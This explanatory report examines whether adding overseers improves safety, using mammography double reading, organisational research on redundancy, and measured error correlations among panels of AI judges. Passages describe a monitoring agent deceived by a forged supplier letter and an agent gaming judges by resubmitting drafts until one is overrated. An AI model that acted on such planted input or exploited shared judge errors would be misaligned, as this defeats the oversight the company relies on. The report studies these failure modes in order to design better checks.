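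Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used data on 1.1 million women in England to examine what happens when the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Among women attending for the first time, if the first reader had chosen recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when that decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had not chosen recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not the decision was visible.

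In England, disagreements go to arbitration by a third reader or a panel. When the second reader goes along with a recall, the case can skip arbitration. Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration, 3.96% compared with 4.16%, and found about the same number of cancers. Some of the difference in recalls probably had other causes, because first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier decision to see.

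Cooper and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch study in which the screening programme alternated each month between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader and showing it. Hiding it increased recalls from 2.8% to 3.3% of women and raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 76% to 83%. The two countries' results are compatible because they handled disagreements differently. The Dutch programme recalled every woman the readers disagreed about, so more disagreement meant more recalls, while in England arbitrators could dismiss a false alarm. An independent check produces more disagreements, and its value depends partly on how the organisation handles those disagreements.

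### Replacing a reader with AI

Radiologists are scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to maintain double reading. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could reduce the need for it. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading, and Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

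In the AI group, software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or higher they could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
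| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom readers correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The workload figure comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises that analysis, which found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so only around one woman in nine had a second radiologist look at her images.

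The share of cancers caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, but the 12% drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the data rule out an increase above about 18%.

In the table, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Going by these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some of the women, but other cancers might never have caused any harm. The trial is therefore better evidence of increased detection than of reduced harm.

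For most women in the AI group, one radiologist using a program replaced two radiologists, and detection improved. This is strong evidence that a screening service with software this good can drop the second human reader for low-scoring images. It isn't evidence about an independent AI check, because the radiologist saw the program's score and made the decision. The trial also tested sorting, scores and marks together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

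ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by the *Ten Years* review, comes closer to testing independence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in that trial couldn't see the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00–1.09), so the AI could replace one radiologist without a loss in detection. The AI alone found 0.98 times as many as two radiologists (0.93–1.04). Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone.

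Neither trial establishes how the AI's marks affect the radiologists who see them. In a Korean study where a single radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised the number of cancers found by 13.8% with no significant change in recalls, so marks can help on average. They could still make radiologists less careful with the areas the software left unmarked, as seems to have happened to the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot. The Swedish interval-cancer results suggest that any such effect was too small to cancel the benefits. Researchers could measure it by having radiologists record an opinion before seeing the marks in a randomly chosen half of the cases, then comparing the two halves on how often radiologists missed cancers that the software also missed.

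## Can adding overseers make an organisation less safe?

As long as nobody works less carefully, adding an overseer can't raise the chance that everyone misses the same problem. At worst, the extra overseer adds nothing, like a second nurse who catches no new errors and wastes a few minutes. But overseers also hold keys and passwords, know about each other, and make their managers feel safer. Political scientists and sociologists have argued for decades about whether these side effects can outweigh the extra checking.

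### The case for duplication and overlap

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969) begins with an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau applied this idea to public administration, where managers tended to see offices with overlapping jobs as waste.

The argument for redundancy is partly that a backup can take over and partly that extra parts help reveal errors. In passages reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau writes that if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". A government that doesn't know which policy will work should therefore try several at once and keep them separate, because each is an experiment that needs a comparison.

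The same applies to the clerk who approves payments. A fraud that the clerk misses looks like any other paid invoice until someone complains. If a second clerk checks the same invoices separately, every disagreement means that one of them made a mistake. The company learns nothing this way about the frauds that both clerks miss.

### What the Berkeley group saw at sea

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied three organisations that rarely failed at dangerous work: an electricity grid, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These became known as *high-reliability organisations*. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the carriers, where much of the redundancy came from people with overlapping duties.

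When an aircraft lands on a carrier, four arresting-gear engines have to be ready to stop it, and a wrong setting can pull off its tailhook or let it roll into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in, and two other stations repeat the settings. The listeners know the routine well enough to react almost at once to anything unusual, though their checks aren't independent, because they hear one another. Even the lowest-ranking people on deck must stop flights if they see a danger, and they aren't punished for false alarms.

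By April 1987, the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million engine settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. That record is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three losses per million settings. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million.

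Rochlin and colleagues attribute the carriers' reliability to the overlap and the crew's familiarity with each other's jobs. But no carrier operated with half as many people listening in for comparison, and the crews also trained constantly. The researchers describe their comparisons with other organisations as far from complete. The grid and air traffic control relied on long training and stable teams, while a carrier replaced nearly its whole crew about every forty months. This suggests that an organisation can be reliable without a stable staff, but it doesn't show whether it needs overlap.

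The way the group chose its cases is a bigger problem. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, researchers gave an organisation the label if it could have failed catastrophically many times but didn't, so one with just as much overlap and a terrible record would not have qualified. Karlene Roberts, one of the carrier researchers, points out in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units they studied didn't necessarily represent the larger organisations. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's many tasks.

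The "high-reliability" label can also change after an accident. The submarine USS *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat after two crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain's actions had not done so. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability within hours. If an accident is enough to remove the label, no accident can be evidence against the theory.

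### More parts, more ways to fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are to be expected in systems where parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Redundancy adds parts, so it can make unforeseen interactions more likely. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports Perrow's argument that the space shuttle had so many backups that even its designers found its workings mysterious.

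A safety device can itself start an accident. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* cites the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where part of an emergency device broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant. Backups can also raise false alarms. Downer mentions Sagan's finding that false indications from backup and safety systems in the American missile-warning network nearly triggered nuclear war.

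Redundant parts usually need something to decide which of them to trust. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but in the 1989 Kegworth crash the pilot shut down the wrong engine. Adding a second part to make this decision only helps if something else decides which of the two to trust when they disagree. Downer explains that designers have to stop adding parts at some point, so they end up with a single part that must work.

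When three overseers check a payment, software has to collect their verdicts and apply the approval rule. If the software records an AI judge that timed out as having approved, adding judges creates more chances for this error. Brooker (2019), an engineer writing about computer systems, warns that people who add redundancy easily underestimate the risk from the added complexity.

These cases show that backups can cause accidents, but not how often they cause them relative to how often they prevent them. A backup that causes an accident is investigated, while one that works may be recorded only in a maintenance log. Downer observes that critics of redundancy calculations rarely object to redundancy itself, and that all civil aircraft depend heavily on it for safety.

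### How a new guard could help the attackers

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, drew on Perrow's theory to warn that more guards could make the sites less secure through common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation.

*Common-mode failure* is another name for common-cause failure. The beta-factor model assumes that adding components leaves the risk of one unchanged, but Sagan considers faults that the extra component brings with it. The example, which Farnam Street reprints, is a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures take out all the other engines too. If each engine fails with a small probability p, the chance of losing all power with n engines is roughly

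0.4np + (0.6p)ⁿ.

The chance of a crash is p with one engine, about 0.8p with two and about 1.2p with three, so the second engine makes the aircraft a little safer, but the third makes it more dangerous than it was with one. The 40% is only an illustration, but Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. A failure of this type occurred in 1989, when the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems.

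Adding guards carries a risk similar to that of the burning engine, because each new guard is a potential insider whom attackers could recruit and who already has a weapon and a pass.

An outsider can turn an AI overseer into an insider threat by deceiving it. Suppose the manufacturer adds a monitoring agent that reads suppliers' letters and, to save time, lets it correct the supplier file. A forged letter could then trick the agent into changing the account number on file. The rule layer would check the next invoice against that file and pass it, whereas without the new agent it would have caught the fraud. The company can avoid this failure by giving the agent read-only access to the file.

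### When each person leaves it to the others

Sagan calls social loafing *shirking*. For example, the clerk may read payments less carefully once the company adds a second AI judge. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, points out that earlier work on redundant agencies treated their behaviour as fixed, and so ignored this kind of response.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when shirking would cancel the benefit of extra people. Each of n team members chooses a miss rate π, and a lower miss rate takes more effort, at a cost c(π). If everyone misses an error, each member suffers a penalty B. When an error is present with probability π₀, each member settles on the point where

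π₀πⁿ⁻¹B = −c′(π).

The left side is what a member gains from being slightly more careful, and the right side is the extra effort this takes. In a larger team, other people are more likely to catch the error, so the gain is smaller and everyone chooses a higher miss rate.

The effect of team size on the joint miss rate, πⁿ, depends on how the effort needed to halve a person's miss rate changes as that rate falls. If each halving takes the same extra effort, the joint miss rate is the same for every team size. For example, if one person working alone misses 10%, two people miss 32% each and three miss 46% each, so the team always misses 10%. Adding people lowers the joint miss rate if each halving takes more effort than the last, and raises it if each takes less.

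A quick look at an invoice takes seconds and a call to the supplier takes ten minutes, so checking more carefully probably takes progressively more effort, and a second clerk should still help somewhat. In the model, people also care only about their own effort and the penalty, which is a pessimistic assumption.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, blames shirking for the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in reviews, and none noticed that some switches were apparently upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the problem, but the crash doesn't demonstrate this, because the reviewers may all have worked from the same misleading documents. Norman also describes a danger that isn't on Sagan's list. Conscientious workers get round safety measures that stop them from doing their jobs, for example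 by propping open a locked door. Similarly, if a company requires four approvals for each payment, its approvers may share passwords at the end of the month.

### Safer, so riskier

*Overcompensation* means taking more risk because you feel protected. Sagan cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet.

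Sagan's main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, worried about the cold's effect on the first seal. Four senior managers there at first supported a delay. According to Sagan, all four changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. But the cold had made both seals less resilient.

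The decision has other explanations. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules and culture had come to allow risks unless someone could prove they were extreme. Sagan replies that her argument doesn't explain why the engineers failed to press harder for a delay. All three explanations could be partly right, and we can't tell from one launch how much the second seal mattered.

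With AI agents, overcompensation would probably mean giving the agents more to do. Suppose a clerk who checks an agent's payments misses 10% of the bad ones, and the company adds a second clerk who is just as good. The company assumes that the clerks' errors are unrelated and expects the two together to miss 1%, so it lets the agent handle five times as many payments and expects losses to halve. If the correlation between the clerks' errors is 0.3, they actually miss 3.7%, and losses rise by 85%. A company might reasonably accept higher losses in exchange for handling more payments, but this one expanded because it wrongly expected losses to fall.

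### Where the total turns down

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply published alongside Sagan's article, restates its calculation of the effect of shirking. A guard working alone is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With n guards, each one's effectiveness is therefore

e = 0.75 − 0.15(n − 1).

If any one guard is enough to stop an attack and guards fail independently, the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The next table compares this probability with those for a force that never shirks and for two milder versions of shirking that Bunn proposes. In these versions, each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

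| Guards | No shirking | Sagan: minus 15 points | Bunn: times 0.85 | Bunn: times 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumptions, total security is highest with two guards. Four guards provide barely more security than one, and six provide none because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero. If each added guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, total security peaks at five guards, then falls slowly, and drops below that of a single guard only at fourteen. With a multiplier of 0.95, total security levels off near 100%.

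Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many sites around the world use large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't see effectiveness collapse at six. This is weak evidence because it only shows what managers believe, and hospitals believed in double checks for decades without testing them. A better reason to doubt the collapse is that people who share a job rarely stop working altogether.

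Laboratory results can test the second row of the table. If a guard working alone is 75% effective, adding a second lowers their combined effectiveness only if sharing the job pushes each guard below 50%. In the Berlin experiments, people who shared the monitoring checked or detected about a quarter less than people working alone. A loss of that size would leave each guard 56% effective and the pair 81% effective, so the second guard would still help. The experiments didn't test teams of three or more, where the curves differ most.

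### Bunn's case for more guards

Bunn accepts Sagan's mechanisms and adds others. If a site meets a new quota by making its guards work overtime, they get tired. If it hires in a hurry, it may train people less and check their backgrounds less thoroughly. Interviews suggested that such things were happening at some American nuclear plants after 2001. But Bunn notes that Sagan never recommends against hiring more guards, and concludes that these arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought.

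More guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win. Although a larger force is more likely to include a traitor, one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its most critical tasks.

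The point about fighting doesn't apply well to checking payments, because a single objection can be enough to block a payment. The two-person rule does apply, so in the monitoring agent example, a change to the supplier file would need a second approval, preferably from someone who had called the supplier.

### A simulated guard force

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put all three of Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation. In a conference version that gives the equations, the site has eight guards and needs ten. Managers learn about changes in security after an average delay of six months and hire more guards whenever security seems too low. With all three mechanisms switched off, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

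The simulation supports two of the three hypotheses, but only common-mode failure, which comes from infiltrators among the guards, reduces security by itself. The site can properly supervise ten guards, each with a 0.05% chance of being an infiltrator. With twelve guards, each guard's chance jumps to 1%. In the equations, even a small expected number of infiltrators makes the attackers much stronger. With these numbers, eleven guards provide about 99% of the strength the site needs, and twelve provide only about 55%. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which reduces security further. The fall in security therefore depends on a steep jump in the chance of infiltration, which Ghaffarzadegan assumed without data.

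Shirking, the other supported hypothesis, wastes guards and worsens the infiltration problem by prompting more hiring. It doesn't cause a lasting fall in security by itself, but this also follows from an assumption that each guard's effectiveness drops to 70% when the force is 20% larger than it needs to be, and to 55% when it is twice as large, but never lower. Because effectiveness can't fall to zero, as it can in Sagan's calculation, enough hiring always makes up for the shirking.

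Overcompensation doesn't make security backfire in the simulation. Managers open more risky facilities when security looks good and scale back when it looks bad, which keeps the site close to the limit of what its guards can protect. A few infiltrators can then push it past that limit, however weak the attackers were at the start. But the simulated managers always find out how secure the site is after a delay of only a few months. Real managers might go for years without an attack and learn nothing about their guards, so overcompensation could be more dangerous than it is in the simulation.

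Ghaffarzadegan proposes expanding supervision along with the guard force, which raises security to the desired level in the simulation. For a company adding AI overseers, this approach would mean reviewing each one's access and performance before adding the next.

### What anyone has measured

Perrow studied accidents and the Berkeley group studied organisations that had avoided them, so neither could compare accident rates between organisations with more and less redundancy. The Berkeley researchers did watch ordinary work as it happened, an approach that Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits with reviving the study of high-risk organisations. Sagan's argument, Bunn's curves and the simulation all rest on individual cases and assumed numbers.

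Shirking has the best support, because experimenters have measured it directly, but they haven't shown that a pair does clearly worse than one person. The evidence for new insiders and overcompensation consists of plausible mechanisms and a few vivid cases. The closest thing to a measured outcome in a working organisation comes from the American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths. That result is at least as consistent with the checks having had no effect as with their having done harm.

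Bunn wrote that no public data existed on how guards' effectiveness changes with their number, but that mock attacks could provide some. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks, in which teams fire harmless weapons like those used in laser tag. The guards know when a test is taking place, so they would probably shirk less than on an ordinary night. A payments company could run a more realistic test by planting false invoices without warning and varying how many clerks and AI judges examine them. To detect overcompensation, the company would also have to track how much more work it gives the agent after adding each check.

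## Do several AI models checking the same work make different mistakes?

Social loafing shouldn't weaken a panel of AI models that run separately, since a judge that knows nothing about the others can't ease off because of them. The value of each extra judge then depends on how good it is and how much its errors overlap with those of the others. Researchers have measured this overlap on thousands of test items and found that it is large.

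### Why panels mix developers

Organisations use AI judges to grade test answers, filter training data, score a model's outputs during training and monitor deployed systems. In a panel, several judges assess the same item and usually decide the verdict by majority vote. Designers often choose judges from different developers, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kohli notes that early support for this approach came from Verga and colleagues, who found in 2024 that panels of varied models did better than the average single judge.

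But Spiro (2026) suggests in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that models from different companies may make the same mistakes because their training text overlaps, they are fine-tuned in similar ways on people's ratings, and they share a basic architecture. The study didn't test which of these matters.

### Accurate models share more mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

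Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm, but accuracy made a bigger difference. According to the study's regression, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap in a different way. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

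error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, the measure equals the error correlation ρ. Goel and colleagues refined it by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gave to each answer.

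They then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of commonsense traps, found a different pattern among 12 newer models. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open-weight models (models anyone can download), while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. But weaker models fail more often, so they would share more failures than strong models even if their errors were unrelated.

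Joint misses can fall even when the correlation between judges' misses rises. If two judges each miss 20% of bad payments and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of bad payments get past both. If better models cut each judge's miss rate to 5% but raise the correlation to 0.5, 2.6% get past both. The second judge now catches a smaller share of what the first one misses, but the company still loses less money.

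### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already chosen a label, and the most popular label counted as the right answer.

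The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 effective votes. Five judges were worth 1.96. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In three further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

This comparison puts the panel at a disadvantage, because a company wouldn't know in advance which judge would be best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B in the main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second. The average judge in the main test was right on 67.5% of items, so the panel was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which judge was best.

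All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. If a company had sent every disagreement to a person, that person would have had a chance to correct the panel's other 251 errors. But the person would have had to review 68% of the items, because the judges disagreed on that many.

The panel looks more useful under a rule that lets any judge object. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, while the best judge was wrong on 28%. However, all nine were right on only 29% of items, which suggests that the rule would produce many false alarms. These figures apply only loosely to payments, because the judges chose among three labels instead of approving or rejecting.

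Kohli also estimated that if the panel's members had erred independently on items of similar difficulty, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points better than the actual panel. Two more sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of this gap across four tests. One estimated each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and the other gave more weight to judges that had been accurate on other items. A third method, which tried to cancel out the correlations, closed 21% of the gap in one test but did worse than a simple majority in another.

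Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers hardly affected the overlap. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### Do people's errors overlap less?

On the same sentence pairs, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth about 5.8 votes, more than twice as many as the nine models were worth. In two other tests, ten people were worth 4.8 and 4.0 votes.

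The comparison probably favors people. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the pool of 100 rather than following ten actual annotators through the test. More importantly, the most popular human label counted as the right answer, so the 100 people could never all be wrong about an item, as the models could. This limits how far people's errors can overlap. A fairer test would use questions whose answers were established in some other way.

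Spiro found even greater overlap in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 resolved events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with earlier research, which typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the study calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, and subtracting the same outcome from every forecast raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had shown any particular bias. The 0.77 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models shared mistaken beliefs, and the comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way.

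### A panel that beat every member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges that Amazon researchers built to check product data. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a claimed attribute, such as "colour: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The researchers created the judges by giving each of seven models three different prompts, and ran them on 12,726 products in four languages.

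The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. Even so, the panel clearly beat its best member.

| | Average single judge | Best single judge | Whole panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, sentence pairs | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| 21 judges, product data | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% | 2.6 |

In both panels, the best judge was about four points better than the average one. Voting removed about 60% of the average judge's errors on the product data, but only about 14% on the sentence pairs.

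Both results are possible because a majority vote can correct a mistake that a few judges make but not one that most of them make, and the effective number of votes doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, proves that any method that picks one of the panel's answers fails when every answer is wrong.

The product panel's lead is also partly an artefact of how the researchers chose the right answers. A program generated each product description to fit an intended label. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did for 89% of the products, the researchers accepted it without a human check. An expert who later reviewed 400 of these labels would have changed 3% of them.

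These hidden errors inflate the panel's measured accuracy. Applying the expert's error rates to all the unchecked labels would lower it from 95% to about 93%. The best single judge's accuracy might rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how often it was right when it disagreed with the majority on these labels. If it was right on half of the mislabelled items, its accuracy would stay at about 92%, and the panel's lead would shrink from three percentage points to one. A second expert would have changed only 1.2% of the labels, so the correction may be smaller. The evidence still favours the panel, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

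### How much does changing developer help?

In the product panel, using different models helped more than rewording the prompt. Three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models from five families the same true and false claims and recorded how often two models both accepted a false one, which they call *false agreement*. They took verdicts from each model's written answers and from *probes*, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated across models as those in the written answers.

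The next table compares error correlations in three studies.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 21 judges, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 15 models, true and false claims (one type of probe) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The "same family" figure for product data compares the same model under different prompts, so it is naturally higher. In Kohli's main test, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60).

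The lower correlation hardly reduced the number of shared mistakes. With one type of probe, false agreement was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With another, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, respectively. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company that chose models by family alone could easily pick a worse pair.

The formula for joint misses explains why. Suppose two models each accept 21% of false claims, close to the average for the first type of probe. With a correlation of 0.36, they jointly accept about 10.4%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.7%. But if both models accept only 15% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36, they jointly accept 6.8%. A company that can choose between a more accurate second judge and one from another developer should therefore measure both on its own cases rather than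 choose by developer alone.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A company usually doesn't know which of its judges' approvals were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some shared errors anyway. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and the company can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

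The share of pairs in which two judges both accept both claims, the true one and the false one, is called the *consistency floor*, because the rate at which they both accept the false claim can't be lower. Suppose the judges assess 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6% and the actual rate is 10%.

In the other four pairs, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. An observer who doesn't know which claim is true can't tell this from a correct answer. If both judges make this mistake, they agree with each other and neither contradicts itself, so the check would find nothing. For example, two judges who both believe a forged bank letter would accept "this account belongs to the supplier" and reject "this account does not belong to the supplier".

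The consistency floor therefore works worst on judges that are consistently wrong. Across the datasets, it revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. For probes, it revealed between 5% and 77%. A high floor is a clear warning of shared errors, but a low floor gives little reassurance, because a judge trained to answer opposite claims consistently could have a floor close to zero and still share many errors with another judge.

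The method also needs pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. This requirement is easy to meet for sums and account numbers, but harder for questions such as whether a supplier's explanation is plausible.

### Judges that favour related models

A judge can also share errors with the model whose work it assesses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, judges from every family compared the answers from each pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge assessed its own answers.

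Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same model family's answers, since a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. On average, a family's answers received 55.1% support from the judge in that family and 48.3% from the other judges. All four families showed the effect, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

The preference remained when the researchers controlled for answer length, style and estimated quality, and when they used human verdicts as a separate measure of quality. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and controlling for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

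In 55% of comparisons, a judge changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The researchers scored these cases as ties, which may have hidden some of the family preference.

A judge from a different family can have a similar bias. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Kim and colleagues show that this can happen without favouritism, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark the same answer from another model as correct.

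For an AI agent that pays invoices, this means the judge may accept the same explanations that convinced the agent. The experiments measured marks on test questions and preferences between answers, so they don't show how many more bad payments a related judge would approve.

### What averaging can't remove

Some panels average scores instead of counting votes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when judges share an error. In a simple version of their model, each judge's error is c + u, where c is common to all the judges and u is peculiar to that judge. For J judges, the variance of the average error is

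Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Suppose the common error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each judge's own error has a standard deviation of 1. A single judge's total error has a standard deviation of about 1.12. Averaging nine judges reduces this to 0.60, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.51. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5, because they all share the common error.

Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If all nine judges give a supplier's explanation 8 out of 10, it may be good, or it may be a polished forgery that they all overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Someone has to compare the scores with an outside measure of quality, preferably one that works by a different mechanism, such as an exact test.

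A shared error becomes more dangerous when the model being judged can try repeatedly. If an agent drafts K explanations and submits the one with the highest average score, it will tend to pick one that the judges overrate. Apart from any constant bias in the scores, the expected exaggeration is at most

√(2v·ln K),

where v describes the spread of the average error. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of about 1.7. The agent doesn't need to intend any deception for this to happen, because selecting the highest score is enough. The company can reduce the risk by limiting how often an agent may resubmit a payment.

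### Could something else explain the overlap?

Some test items are ambiguous, so shared "errors" on them may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. A third of the items in Kohli's main test came from those on which people disagreed most. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On a different test with fixed answers, where judges chose the better of two responses, they were worth 1.99.

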